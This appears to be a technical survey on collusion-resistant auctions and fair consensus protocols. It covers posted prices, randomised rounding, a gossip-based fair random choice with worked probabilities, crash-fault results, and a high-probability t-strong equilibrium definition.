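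A coalition's total gain can overstate the threat of collusion if the colluders don't trust each other. In *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024) study collusion between buyers and the seller, a concern on blockchains, where the "seller" decides which transactions to include. Suppose the protocol sets a price of 10 but the buyer values the item at only 5. The seller can secretly return 6, so that the buyer gains 1 and the seller gets 4 instead of nothing. But a buyer who values the item at 20 can then claim to value it at 5 and pay 4 instead of 10, so the seller may be worse off for offering the deal.

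Ferreira and colleagues therefore count only collusion in which nobody gains by misleading their partners and every party expects to benefit. This resembles coalition-proof equilibrium. With one buyer, the mechanisms that withstand such collusion are fixed prices that are not too high, and the seller can earn any revenue up to the best possible. If the definition also counts collusion that depends on complete trust, the seller's revenue must be zero.

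### Only posted prices are safe

Goldberg and Hartline prove that for any t ≥ 2, a mechanism is t-truthful in expectation if and only if it is a posted-price mechanism, meaning that each bidder's chance of winning, as a function of their own bid, does not depend on anyone else's bid. In the deterministic case, the seller sets a take-it-or-leave-it price for each bidder before seeing any bids. The prices may differ between bidders, and the seller may draw them at random.

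If no member's bid affects another member's payoff, the coalition maximises its total payoff when each member maximises their own, which each does by bidding truthfully.

For the other direction, take two bidders, i and j, and hold all other bids constant. Suppose i has value v but makes a higher bid, b. Let L(v→b) be the expected payoff that i loses by this, and G(v→b) the expected payoff that j gains. In a 2-truthful mechanism G(v→b) ≤ L(v→b), because otherwise the pair's total would rise. The payment formula implies that

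L(v→b) + L(b→v) = (b − v)(x̄_i(b) − x̄_i(v)),

where L(b→v) is the loss of a bidder with value b who bids v. Neither loss can be negative, so L(v→b), and therefore G(v→b), is at most the product on the right.

Now divide the way from v to b into k equal steps. Bidder j's payoff depends on what i bids and not on i's value, so j's gain over the whole distance is the sum of the gains over the steps. The mechanism has to be 2-truthful for every value that i might have, so the same bound applies to each step, with i's value at the start of the step. Each step is only (b − v)/k long, and the bounds add up to

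(1/k)(b − v)(x̄_i(b) − x̄_i(v)).

If i's bid rises from 0 to 10 and i's chance of winning from 0 to 1, the bound on j's gain is 10 with one step, 0.1 with 100 steps and 0.001 with 10,000. The number of steps k can be as large as we like, so j cannot gain at all. The same argument for lower bids shows that j cannot gain when i's bid falls from b to v, so j cannot lose when it rises from v to b. Bidder j's payoff is therefore the same whatever i bids. This is true for every value j might have, and j's payoff is the area under the curve of j's chance of winning up to that value, so i's bid cannot affect j's chance of winning.

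Intuitively, a bidder whose value is close to the price hardly cares whether they win, so a tiny bribe is enough to change their bid. If that change affected another bidder's price, that bidder could afford the bribe.

A mechanism that is safe against pairs is therefore safe against coalitions of every size. In leader election and with mediators, by contrast, each additional colluder can matter. Schummer had earlier found a similar result for "bribe-proof" rules, under which no one can profitably pay one other person to lie. When there are finitely many outcomes and people's possible values form a connected range, nobody's report can affect anybody else's payoff under such a rule. This remains true even if part of each bribe is lost. *Joint misrepresentation with bribes* (Bu, 2016) also arrives at posted prices for a wider class of preferences, with some additional requirements.

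The theorem depends on the kind of decision. Schummer gives an example where a group chooses a point on a line, such as a room temperature, and each member's payoff falls by 1 for each degree away from their ideal. Choosing the median of the reported ideals is bribe-proof. Moving the outcome one degree from the median lowers the median person's payoff by 1 and raises anyone else's by at most 1, so no single briber can profit. But the median rule does not withstand larger groups. If the ideals are 18, 18, 20, 23 and 23 degrees, the two people at 23 can together pay the person at 20 to report 21, since they gain 2 between them and the median person loses only 1.

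### What posted prices cost

A seller who has to set prices without seeing any bids may do badly. Suppose there are unlimited copies and all the bidders have the same value, but the seller knows only that it lies between 1 and h. Let this value be random, with probability 1/p of being at least p, for every p from 1 to h. Any price p then earns p × 1/p = 1 per bidder on average, while a seller who knew the value could charge it and earn 1 + ln h on average. So for some value, the posted price earns at most a fraction 1/(1 + ln h) of what the best single price would earn, which is about an eighth when h is 1,000.

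The result is even worse for efficiency, the total value that the winners get. Suppose a seller has one item and wants to achieve at least half of the best possible value on average. With three bidders, each must win with probability at least 1/2 when they value the item at 1 and the others value it at 0. Under posted prices, that probability cannot depend on the other bids. If all three value the item at 1, the seller must therefore sell at least 1.5 items on average, but has only one. The same argument with more bidders rules out any constant fraction.

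Rationing does not solve this. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) shows that a single price is open to collusion when there are too few items and a lottery decides who gets them. Suppose one item is priced at 5, and Ann values it at 10, Dan at 8 and Bob at 2. If everyone is truthful, Ann and Dan each have an even chance of winning. If Bob also accepts and passes the item to Ann when he wins, the pair wins two times out of three. Their combined expected payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.33, and Dan's chance falls to one in three. This does not contradict the theorem, because with a lottery each bidder's chance depends on who else accepts.

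Kudva and colleagues use a machine-learning classifier to guess who is colluding. The seller derives a price from the bids of the supposedly honest bidders, using a rule that prevents any winner among them from lowering it, and offers them the items first. Any items left go to the suspected colluders at the same price, so their bids affect neither the price nor the number of items available to them. If the classifier is right about everyone, truthful bidding is best for the honest bidders and for the coalition as a whole. The theorem rules this out only for a seller who must be safe against every possible pair of colluders. Mistakes weaken the guarantee, and mistaking an honest bidder for a colluder is worse than the reverse.

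Micali and Valiant consider t-truthfulness so strong that it has very limited use. They instead let colluders bid however they like, and require only that revenue be at least a certain fraction of a benchmark calculated from the independent bidders' values. This benchmark never falls when more bidders take part, so a truthful mechanism that earns the required fraction for every possible list of bids meets the guarantee whatever the colluders bid. Chen and colleagues go further and try to use what the colluders know about each other's values. Both approaches protect the seller's results but do not make collusion unprofitable.

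### Truthful for almost every coin flip

Goldberg and Hartline keep the total-payoff test but allow it to fail occasionally. A randomised mechanism is t-truthful with high probability if, for any coalition of at most t bidders, with high probability over the mechanism's coin flips, no misreport raises the coalition's total payoff. High probability is defined relative to some quantity, such as the number of winners. Clementi and colleagues describe this relaxation as similar to their high-probability equilibrium.

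The idea comes from Archer and colleagues, who defined it for single bidders. Their auction sells many kinds of items, each in a limited number of copies, and each bidder wants a particular set. The auction first calculates an ideal allocation in which bidders may get fractions of their sets. A bidder whose fraction is 0.3 then wins with probability 0.3. Occasionally this sells too many copies of some item, and everyone who wants that item goes without.

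Those rare cases of overselling break exact truthfulness. In one example, 51 bidders want a single copy. The first bidder has a fraction of 0.5 and the others have 0.01 each, so the first bidder gets the item with probability 0.5 × 0.99^50, or about 0.30. If this bidder raises the bid, the fractions change to 0.51 for the first bidder, 0.49 for one rival and 0 for the rest. The higher bid lowers the first bidder's chance of winning to 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26. With enough copies of each item, overselling is very unlikely. When no item is oversold, each winner pays the lowest bid that would have won with the same coin flips, and lying does not help.

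Archer and colleagues argue that bidders will not bother to look for a profitable lie, because one exists only for a few outcomes of the mechanism's coin flips, finding it requires knowing the other bids, and it may backfire otherwise. Truthfulness with high probability also does not assume that bidders ignore risk. But it limits only the probability that a lie is profitable, not the size of the gain. If a lie gains 5,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise costs 1, the mechanism can be truthful with high probability although the liar expects to gain about 4. Archer and colleagues therefore adjusted their auction to be truthful in expectation as well, by dropping some winners at random so that a higher bid never lowers a bidder's chances of winning.

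#### The coalition comes before the coin flips

In Goldberg and Hartline's definition, the coalition is fixed before the coins are flipped. The coin flips that let a coalition gain may differ from one coalition to another, so in almost every run there may be some coalition that could gain.

Their auction for k identical items is an example. Each bidder enters a sample with probability 1/k, and the highest bid in the sample becomes the price. The bidder who made that bid could often get a lower price by bidding less. With 1,000 items and 20,000 bidders, the sample contains about 20 people, so there is almost always such a bidder. But a given group of ten cannot know beforehand whether any of its members will be sampled, and the chance of that is at most 1 per cent.

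### Rounding that hides a coalition's bids

To do better than posted prices, the seller must learn from the bids without giving a small coalition any influence. Suppose there are unlimited copies, 1,000 bidders would pay 2, and 670 of them would pay 3. A price of 3 earns 2,010 and a price of 2 earns 2,000, so the seller chooses 3. If ten of the 670 bid 2 instead, a price of 3 seems to earn only 1,980. The seller then chooses 2, and each of the ten saves 1.

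The solution is for the seller to pick y at random between 0 and 1 and round the number of bidders at each price down to the nearest number of the form c^(j+y), where j is an integer and c > 1 is a constant. With c = 2 and y = 0.3, the possible rounded values include 315, 630 and 1,261. Both 1,000 and 670 round down to 630, so a price of 3 appears to earn 1,890 and a price of 2 only 1,260. If ten bidders lie, the count of 670 falls to 660, which also rounds to 630, and the price remains 3.

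A coalition of t bidders can change a count of m by at most t in either direction. It has no influence if no threshold lies between m − t and m + t. On a logarithmic scale to base c, the thresholds are exactly 1 apart, and y shifts them all by the same random amount. The probability that one of them falls in the interval is therefore the length of the interval on that scale, log_c((m + t)/(m − t)). The rounded count is safe from the coalition with probability

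1 − log_c((m + t)/(m − t)).

With c = 2, m = 1,000 and t = 10, the interval runs from 990 to 1,010, and log₂(1,010/990) is about 0.029. The coalition therefore has no influence with a probability of about 97 per cent. It may have influence when y is between about 0.951 and 0.980. For example, y = 0.96 puts a threshold at 996. A true count of 1,000 then rounds down to 996, but if ten bidders lie and lower the count to 990, it rounds down to 498.

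| Bidders at the price (m) | Coalition (t) | Safe with c = 2 | Safe with c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 97.1% | 98.6% |

A coalition's chance of influence depends on its share of the bidders. For a coalition of ten, the chance falls towards zero as the auction grows, but a coalition that always makes up 1 per cent of the bidders has a 3 per cent chance however large the auction is. A larger c lowers the chance but makes the rounding coarser, since the rounded count can be as low as 1/c of the true one.

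#### Why the thresholds have to be random

The rounding comes from *Competitiveness via Consensus* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2003), which used it for a different purpose, in auctions without collusion. In that paper, several processors each hold a slightly different lower bound on some number and must agree on a common one without communicating, though they all see the same random numbers.

No fixed rule can give a useful lower bound on the count and also keep a coalition from changing that bound. Suppose a rule g always gave the same result for v and v/ρ, where ρ > 1 is a constant. Then g(v) = g(v/ρ) = g(v/ρ²), and so on down towards zero, so the lower bound would have to be zero. Any useful fixed rule therefore has thresholds, and a coalition that knows them can gain whenever the count is close to a threshold. A single coin flip between two sets of thresholds that are far enough apart makes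 the processors agree with probability at least 1/2, because the count can be close to a threshold in at most one set.

#### From a rounded count to an auction

Goldberg and Hartline's profit auction considers a series of prices, each α times the one before. It multiplies each price by the rounded number of bidders who would pay it, and charges all winners the price with the highest product. For every outcome of its coin flips, the auction earns at least 1/(cα) of what the best single price would earn, where c is the constant used in the rounding. If c and α are both 2, that is at least a quarter. A posted price cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the best single price's revenue.

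A coalition can always push the price up, but this does not help its members. It gains only if it lowers the price, and for that one of the rounded counts has to change. The figure of 97 per cent is for a single count, while the auction needs all the counts that could matter to be safe at once. A lower price can win only if many more bidders would pay it, so the counts that matter become larger as the price falls and the chances of failure shrink quickly. Adding them up, Goldberg and Hartline find that all the counts are safe with probability at least

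1 + log_c(1 − (2ct/m) × α/(α − 1)),

where m is now the number of bidders at the highest price that could matter, minus t. With c = α = 2, t = 10 and m = 1,000, this is about 88 per cent. The chance of failure is proportional to t/m for small t/m, so the guarantee says little if only a few bidders would pay the best price. The seller can exclude prices with fewer than a certain number of buyers, but may then miss the chance to sell to a few rich ones.

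For a limited number k of items, the random-sample auction uses the same rounding to estimate how many bidders would pay the price. If there are too many, it offers the item to each bidder with a probability low enough that it rarely sells more than k. With 1,000 items and a coalition of ten, the chance that the coalition can influence the result is at most about 7 per cent, mostly because of the rounding. The auction guarantees only 1/32 of the best possible efficiency on average, although this is a worst-case bound. Colluders who can pass items to each other can still gain from this auction. The profit auction is safe even then, because every winner pays the same price and there are enough copies for everyone.

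## A fair random choice by gossip, and why it is not an exact equilibrium

The consensus protocol of Clementi and colleagues makes the fair random choice of the running example. As in Goldberg and Hartline's auctions, a coalition can gain only for a few unlucky outcomes of the coin flips, but this still keeps the protocol from being an exact t-strong equilibrium. *Fair Leader Election among Selfish Agents* (Proietti, 2016) summarised an earlier version of this work.

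The protocol picks one agent at random, and everybody adopts that agent's colour. An agent has no reason to misstate its colour, because the statement matters only if the protocol picks that agent. Halpern and Vilaça point out that designers have little choice here. The two colours and failure make three possible outcomes, and a theorem by Gibbard implies that the only random rules under which nobody gains by lying about their preferences pick a person at random and follow that person's wishes.

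It is hard to make the pick with few messages and no trusted party. In earlier protocols every agent sends something to every other agent, which takes on the order of n² messages. Clementi and colleagues use the GOSSIP model, where an agent can open a connection to only one other agent per round, either to send it a short message (a push) or to ask for one (a pull). Any agent can reach any other, connections are private, and the two connected agents know each other's true identifiers.

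Some agents may be dead from the start, but none fail later. An adversary who knows the protocol chooses the dead agents, up to a fixed fraction of the total. Fairness is then measured over the live agents only.

### The protocol, phase by phase

Let m = n³ and q = γ log n, where γ is a constant. With n = 1,000 agents, m is a billion, and the examples below use q = 14, about twice the natural logarithm of 1,000.

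1. **Vote intentions.** Each agent draws up a list of q votes. A vote consists of a random number from 1 to m and a random agent to receive it.
2. **Commitment.** In each of q rounds, every agent pulls the list of a randomly chosen agent and keeps a copy. If that agent does not answer, the copy shows zeros for all its votes.
3. **Voting.** In each of q rounds, every agent pushes one of its votes to the intended recipient. Each agent then adds up the votes it has received and takes the remainder after division by m. It writes a certificate with this total, the votes and their senders, its colour and its identifier.
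4. **Find-min.** The agent with the smallest total wins. For q rounds, every agent asks a random agent for the smallest certificate it has seen so far, and keeps it if it is smaller than its own.
5. **Coherence.** For q rounds, every agent pushes its smallest certificate to a random agent. An agent that receives a certificate different from its own makes the protocol fail, for instance by adopting a colour that does not exist.
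6. **Verification.** Every agent checks that the votes in the winning certificate add up to the stated total and agree with the lists it copied in phase 2. If they do, it adopts the winner's colour. Otherwise it makes the protocol fail.

If each agent drew its own number, a cheat would claim the lowest. In the protocol, other agents' votes determine the total, and a single vote that the cheat cannot foresee makes the total completely random. The certificate lists the votes so that the winner cannot misreport their sum.

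The commitment phase guards against agents that choose their votes late. Without it, an agent could wait until its ally had received all its other votes and then send the number that brings the ally's total to 0. The same trick defeats the simple sum in leader election. With the commitment phase, any agent that copied the late voter's list will see that the vote has changed. An agent that refuses to show its list is treated as having committed to votes of zero, so refusing does not help it.

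Each agent holds only about 14 of the 1,000 lists, so without the coherence phase a coalition could show a false certificate only to agents that hold no copy of the relevant list, and they would accept it. When everybody has the same certificate, the agents that hold a copy of that list also check it.

### Good runs and what they cost

Clementi and colleagues call an honest run good if every live agent receives on the order of log n votes, no two totals are equal, and the smallest certificate reaches every live agent in the find-min phase. In a good run, no agent has a reason to make the protocol fail. By symmetry, each live agent is equally likely to have the smallest total, so the choice is fair.

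With 1,000 live agents and q = 14, an agent receives 14 votes on average, and the chance that at least one agent receives none is about one in 1,200. There are 499,500 pairs of agents, and the two agents in a pair have the same total with a probability of one in a billion, so the chance of any tie is about one in 2,000.

Spreading the certificate takes longer. At first, the number of agents that have it roughly doubles each round. Once half of them have it, the fraction without it falls to a quarter, a sixteenth and a 256th in the next three rounds. With average luck, 14 rounds are just enough. But there is a 14 per cent chance that nobody pulls from the first holder in the first two rounds, in which case the remaining 12 rounds are usually too few. A real system would therefore need a larger q. The theorem requires only that γ be large enough, given the fraction of agents that may be dead.

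The four communication phases take 4q rounds, so the running time is O(log n). For 1,000 agents and q = 14, that is 56 rounds of 1,000 connections each, or 56,000 in total, whereas a single exchange between all pairs takes 999,000 messages. For a million agents and q = 28, the protocol needs 112 million connections, compared with about a trillion messages for the all-pairs exchange.

The gossip messages are longer because a list or certificate contains on the order of log n votes, each with on the order of log n digits. With n agents and O(log n) rounds, the total communication is O(n log³ n). The earlier protocols need at least on the order of n² messages and memory proportional to n for each agent.

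### The member that nobody has checked

The commitment phase works only if somebody outside the coalition copies each member's list. Agents pull at random, so sometimes no outsider copies a member's list, and that member knows it because it sees who pulls from it.

Suppose agents A and B both support red, and nobody outside the pair has pulled B's list by the end of the commitment phase. B uses one of its pushes in the voting phase to tell A this. When the phase ends, A adds up the votes it has really received. If the sum leaves a remainder of 417 million when divided by a billion, A adds a vote of 583 million from B to its certificate, which brings the remainder to 0.

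This passes every check in the published algorithm. No total can be lower than 0, so A's certificate spreads to everybody and the coherence phase finds no conflict. In the verification phase the votes add up correctly. The only false vote is B's, and no outsider has B's list, so everybody adopts red.

The protocol is not even an exact Nash equilibrium, because an agent can gain by deviating without an ally. The algorithm draws the recipient of each vote from all n agents, including the voter, so an agent can legitimately draw itself. An agent whose list nobody has copied can therefore invent a vote from itself to itself.

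#### How often this happens

In one round, a given agent pulls from B with probability 1/1,000. If 999 other agents each pull 14 times, the chance that none of these 13,986 pulls reaches B is

(1 − 1/1000)^13,986 ≈ 0.00000084,

or a little less than one in a million. A larger coalition gets more chances, and also has fewer outsiders to fear. With 50 members, the chance that at least one of them has escaped all outsiders is about one in 12,000. Dead agents help the cheats too. If half of the 1,000 agents are dead, a given live agent goes unchecked about once in 1,100 runs, so q has to be larger to compensate.

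If red has 30 per cent of the supporters, the trick raises red's chance of winning from 0.3 to almost 1 in the runs where it is available. In all other runs the agent follows the protocol and loses nothing, so a lone agent's average gain over all runs is about 0.7 × 0.00000084, or six ten-millionths.

The agent runs no risk of detection, but it does run a small risk of a tie. If another agent's total is also 0, two different certificates circulate and the protocol will probably fail. A tie occurs mainly when some agent has received no votes, which has a probability of about one in 1,200. With χ = 10, the risk of a tie lowers the agent's expected payoff by less than 0.01, compared with a gain of 0.7 from the trick. This risk shrinks as the network grows, provided γ is large enough, so no fixed χ deters the trick in large networks.

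More rounds make the opportunity to cheat rarer but never remove it. With 28 pull rounds, the chance that nobody checks a given agent is less than one in a trillion. A fixed timetable of who pulls from whom would guarantee every list 14 readers, but a coalition of 15 could then consist of one agent and all the readers of its list. Having everybody copy every list would close the gap, but it would take the n² messages that the protocol is meant to avoid. This argument applies only to this protocol and does not prove that every gossip protocol must have such a gap.

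#### A looser check in the printed algorithm

The argument so far assumes that the verification phase catches every difference between the votes agents declared and those in the certificate. As printed, the algorithm compares only votes that appear in both places, which, taken literally, would let an agent leave out votes it had received. An agent with 14 votes could choose among 16,384 subsets, and the smallest of the resulting totals would be lower than those of all 999 other agents more than nine times out of ten.

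The proof by Clementi and colleagues requires the stricter check, in which an agent also objects if the certificate omits a vote that the agent copied or contains a vote that the sender did not declare. This check is easy to add, and honest runs would still pass it. It does not stop an unchecked member, because nobody has a copy to compare.

### Making every message public

If all messages were public, no member could go unchecked, but coalitions could still gain in other ways. *Rationality in the Full-Information Model* (Gradwohl) studies leader election by public messages, where a player may wait to see the others' messages in a round before sending its own. Gradwohl assumes that players want to be elected and do not care who wins otherwise. Other research on this model usually leaves out payoffs and concerns how many bad players a protocol can withstand. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping,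 Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2025) tightens the known limits on that number.

In the three-player version of one of Gradwohl's protocols, player 3 picks player 1 or player 2 at random. The picked player names player 3 as leader with probability 1/3, and otherwise names whichever of players 1 and 2 was not picked. Each player wins with probability 1/3, and nobody can raise their own chance alone, because the player who names the leader cannot name himself. But if players 1 and 2 agree never to name player 3, each wins with probability 1/2.

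Gradwohl proves that this is unavoidable. In every such protocol that is an equilibrium for single players, some pair can deviate together in a way that helps one of them and doesn't hurt the other, and any coalition of n − 1 players can deviate so that every member gains. Intuitively, if no player can influence their own chance of winning, other players must be able to influence it, and they can do so without hurting themselves.

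When each player strictly ranks all the results, no protocol in this model is an equilibrium, even when players can only deviate alone, because the last player whose message affects the result would choose the one he prefers. Gradwohl notes that this proof no longer applies if players may gain a small ε by deviating. These results do not carry over directly to the gossip protocol, which has private connections and, like Abraham and colleagues' synchronous leader election, rounds in which everybody acts at once.

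### A lie told blind

The unchecked member can lie safely because it knows that nobody has its list. If pulls were anonymous, it could not be sure of this, and lying would be risky.

Suppose every agent supports its own colour, so that the task is leader election, and one agent's total is 500 million. It will almost certainly lose, since it would win only if the other 999 totals were all larger. Following the protocol is therefore worth about 0 to this agent. If it invents a vote from itself to bring its total to 0, it wins if nobody copied its list, which has a probability a of about 0.00000084. Otherwise the protocol fails. Ignoring ties, its expected payoff from lying is

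a − (1 − a)χ.

This is positive only if χ is less than about one in 1.2 million, so even a tiny penalty for failure deters the lie. If χ is 0, the agent has nothing to lose by trying. An agent that expects to win, or whose colour has many other supporters, has more to lose, because failure also removes the chance that its colour would have won anyway. If red has a 30 per cent chance without the lie, a red agent will not tell a lie that has a one-in-a-million chance of working, even if χ is 0.

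### Why failure must be no better than losing

Every check relies on agents being able to make the protocol fail, and cheating agents can do this too. In the find-min phase, agents also learn, before the protocol ends, which certificate is likely to win. Agents that would rather have no result than lose could therefore abort every run they were likely to lose.

Suppose failure has a payoff of f instead of −χ. In the example, a red agent that follows the protocol expects 0.3. If it aborts whenever red is about to lose, it expects 0.3 + 0.7f, which is higher for any positive f. Yifrach and Mansour make the same point about leader election, where a processor that preferred failure to a particular leader would abort once it saw that leader was going to win. They rule this out by assuming that any leader is better than none, which they call "solution preference". *Cheating by Duplication* makes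 the same assumption. Yifrach and Mansour consider it reasonable because electing a leader is usually only a preliminary step. If it fails, the main computation fails too, which doesn't benefit the cheat either.

Whether this holds depends on what happens after a failure. If the agents start again, a failed run gives red another draw, worth 0.3 rather than 0 or less. A red agent that aborted every losing run would ensure that red eventually won, as long as nobody else did the same. If blue and green had such agents too, no run would ever finish.

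The loss from delay may be large enough to prevent this. If each restart reduces the red agent's utility by c, aborting until red wins gives it an expected utility of 1 − (7/3)c, because red needs 1/0.3 runs on average and therefore 7/3 restarts. This is better than 0.3 whenever c is less than 0.3. In general, the loss per restart has to be at least as large as the colour's share of supporters. That is a demanding condition for a colour with 60 per cent support, but in leader election among 1,000 agents a loss of 0.001 is enough.

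Excluding the culprit from the next run would also help, but the culprit is hard to identify. The connections are private, so an agent that aborts for its own benefit can claim that another agent sent it a conflicting certificate.

The problem is worse when silence is enough to stop a protocol. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (2024) covers participants who profit by abstaining. Others can't tell an abstaining participant from a crashed machine, so penalties can't single it out. With 100 participants, no consensus protocol is robust against such players in the paper's sense if colluding and faulty participants together number between 34 and 49.

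### Crashes in the middle of a run

In the gossip protocol, any dead agents are dead from the start. Clementi and colleagues chose this limited kind of fault because of a result by Halpern and Vilaça on fair consensus in a synchronous network where every agent can message all the others in each round. Halpern and Vilaça proved that if even one agent may crash during the run, no protocol is an equilibrium against an adversary who chooses both the agents' starting colours and the pattern of crashes. Equilibrium here means that no agent can gain by deviating, even if it knows the adversary's choices.

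For the proof, suppose agent i supports red and everybody else supports blue. If i crashes before it sends anything, the others cannot tell this from a run in which everybody supports blue, so blue must win. If i does not crash, fairness requires that red win with positive probability.

Now let i crash a little later each time, so that it sends one more message before it stops. At some point red's chance of winning changes from zero to a positive number. The message that makes the difference goes to some agent j, who supports blue. If j pretends not to have received it, the run looks the same to the other agents as the previous one, in which blue is certain to win, so j gains by lying.

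The penalty for failure does not deter the lie, because the lie does not cause a failure. The agents still agree on a colour, but the choice is no longer fair. The proof also needs an agent to crash partway through sending its messages. It therefore does not apply to the gossip protocol, where each agent is either silent throughout or alive throughout.

#### Pretending to crash

An agent would rarely know that it had received the decisive message, so Halpern and Vilaça also consider crashes that happen at random, where an agent weighs the possible crash patterns by their probabilities. An equilibrium is then possible, though an obvious protocol still fails.

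In that protocol, each agent sends everybody its preference and some random numbers, and the agents forward what they have heard for f + 1 rounds, where f is the largest number of crashes that can occur. They then use the random numbers to pick one of the agents whose messages got through. Suppose agent 2 crashes in the first round, after reaching only agent 1. If agent 1 now pretends to crash as well, nobody else learns agent 2's preference, but everybody already has agent 1's. This raises agent 1's chance of being picked from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). But if f other agents really do crash, the rest count f + 1 crashes, realise that somebody is lying and make the protocol fail.

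With payoffs of 1, 0 and −χ, the expected gain for an agent that is alone in its preference is at least

α × (1/(n − 1) − 1/n) − (1 + χ)β,

where α is the probability that the trick works and β the probability that exactly f others crash. Take 10 agents, f = 5, an independent 1 per cent chance that each agent crashes, and α = 1 in 10,000. Then β is about 1.2 in 100 million, and the trick pays unless χ is above about 90. Preparing for more crashes makes matters worse, because β shrinks and the lie becomes safer.

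#### An equilibrium when crashes are random

Halpern and Vilaça's protocol picks only among agents that seem to be alive in the first round without a new crash. Such a round exists because there are f + 1 rounds and at most f crashes. An agent that pretends to crash therefore normally removes its own preference from the draw. If 10 agents seem to be alive and four of them, including this agent, support red, pretending to crash lowers red's chance from 4/10 to 3/9.

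Pretending to crash can still help in one way. If the agent has just learned of someone else's crash and does not pass this on, the others may settle on an earlier round as the first one without a crash. Halpern and Vilaça assume that news rarely depends on one agent to spread it, which limits the chance of this effect to 1 in 10 in the example. Even if red always won in those cases, its overall chance would be at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 3/9 = 0.4, no better than with honesty.

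The agents also split their random numbers into shares, as in secret sharing, and reveal them only in the last round, so nobody can work out the result in time to change it. Each message contains a fresh random number that serves as a receipt. An agent that falsely claims to have heard from another has to guess this number, and will usually guess wrong. When an agent detects an inconsistency, it makes the protocol fail.

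The result is a Nash equilibrium when up to n − 2 of the n agents crash, under two assumptions about how crashes occur. First, if an agent does not seem to have failed, its information must reach some survivor even when one other agent stays silent, except with probability at most 1/(2M), where M is the number of agents apparently alive. Second, all agents must be equally likely to crash. This is reasonable for identical computers, and it allows several to crash together, but it does not hold if one machine is known to be unreliable.

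*Rational Uniform Consensus with General Omission Failures* (2022) extends the approach to machines that keep running but lose some of their messages. It gives a Nash equilibrium if fewer than about half of the agents (up to 49 of 100) have such failures at the same time. The result also requires failures and preferences to be "blind", which means, among other things, that an agent cannot predict that its value would do better if the decision came in one round rather than another.

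These are all guarantees against a single deviating agent. Halpern and Vilaça say that a small variant of their protocol also withstands coalitions, but they omit the proof, which they expect to be much more complicated. Their assumption about the spread of information also becomes harder to satisfy, because a coalition can agree not to pass something on. If 10 of 12 agents collude and one of the other two crashes, its information must still reach the last honest agent with a probability of at least 23/24, without any help from the coalition. They consider the assumption appropriate only if colluding and crashing agents together are not a large fraction of the network. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) studies rational users and crashes together in blockchains.

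## The high-probability t-strong equilibrium: definition, proof and weak points

The gossip protocol is not an exact equilibrium because, with 1,000 agents, any given agent can cheat undetected in slightly less than one run in a million. Clementi and colleagues therefore compare payoffs only over runs in which no such rare event occurs.

### The definition

Write r_w for agent w's payoff in a random execution. A protocol P is a high-probability t-strong equilibrium if, for every initial assignment of colours, every coalition C of at most t agents and every alternative protocol P′ for the members of C, there are:

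- a set G of executions of P, with probability at least 1 − 1/n^Θ(1),
- a set G′ of executions in which C follows P′ and everyone else follows P, also with probability at least 1 − 1/n^Θ(1), and
- a member w of C for whom E[r_w | G] ≥ E′[r_w | G′].

Here E[r_w | G] is w's average payoff over the runs in G when everybody follows P, and E′[r_w | G′] is w's average payoff over the runs in G′ when the coalition deviates. The exponent Θ(1) stays between two positive constants as n grows.

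One can read the definition as a contest between an opponent and a defender of the protocol. The opponent chooses the colours, the coalition and the coalition's plan. The defender must then find a large set of honest runs, a large set of runs under the plan, and one coalition member who does no better on average in the second set than in the first.

The defender chooses last, so for each plan he may name a different member, as under Aumann's condition, and choose different sets of runs. Some of this freedom is unavoidable because a coalition that runs different software produces different executions. The definition needs two sets for the same reason. The opponent must name the coalition before the run starts.

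The definition makes sense only for a family of protocols, one for each network size, because for a single network any probability below 1 can count as high. With n = 1,000 agents, for example, 0.9 equals 1 − 1/n^(1/3).

### How far the relaxed condition is from the exact one

Every exact t-strong equilibrium is also a high-probability one, because the defender can let G and G′ contain all executions. Both then have probability 1, the averages are ordinary expected payoffs, and the inequality is Aumann's condition. The converse is false, and the gossip protocol is a counterexample.

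The relaxed condition still limits what the member w can gain over all runs. Suppose that the runs outside G have probability at most δ, and so do the runs outside G′. Payoffs lie between −χ and 1, so a bad run can differ from the average good run by at most 1 + χ. Therefore:

E′[r_w] ≤ E′[r_w | G′] + δ(1 + χ)

E[r_w] ≥ E[r_w | G] − δ(1 + χ)

By the definition, E′[r_w | G′] is at most E[r_w | G]. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

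E′[r_w] − E[r_w] ≤ 2δ(1 + χ).

| Probability of bad runs (δ) | χ = 0 | χ = 10 | χ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000002 | 0.000022 | 0.002 |

For any fixed χ, the limit shrinks towards zero as the network grows. However, if failure is extremely bad, the limit can exceed the difference between winning and losing.

A large gain of this kind is possible in principle. Good honest runs of the gossip protocol never fail, so the comparison leaves out the rare honest runs that do. Suppose honest runs fail once in 1,000 times, χ is 1,000, and some agent could prevent every failure by ignoring a conflict that nobody else had noticed. This agent would gain about 1 on average by deviating. A red agent with a fair chance of 0.3 would gain only 0.7 by making red win every time.

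A gain that is small in absolute terms can also be large for the agent concerned. In leader election among 1,000 agents, each has a fair chance of 0.001, so a gain of 0.002 would triple it. Chung, Chan and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Fairness Meets Multi-Party Protocols*, measure gains relative to the fair share for this reason, since people may play such a game many times. For leader election, δ must therefore be much smaller than 1/n.

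The gain is often far below the limit, because δ includes bad runs that nobody can exploit. The unchecked agent in the previous section gains only about six ten-millionths on average.

### Good runs when a coalition deviates

Call the live agents that do not belong to the coalition outsiders. Clementi and colleagues call a run under a deviation good if all of the following happen:

- In the commitment phase, at least one outsider pulls each live agent's list.
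- By the end of the coherence phase, either the protocol has failed or all outsiders hold the same certificate.
- Each live agent receives a secret vote, meaning a vote from an outsider whose list no coalition member has pulled.

If the coalition is small enough, a random run is good with high probability, whatever the coalition does. Agents outside the coalition follow the protocol, so they pull from and push to random agents, and the coalition cannot prevent this.

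The chance that no outsider copies a given list follows from the same calculation as for the unchecked agent. With α′n outsiders, where α′ is a constant, and q = γ log n random pulls by each, it is

(1 − 1/n)^(α′n·γ log n) ≤ 1/n^(α′γ).

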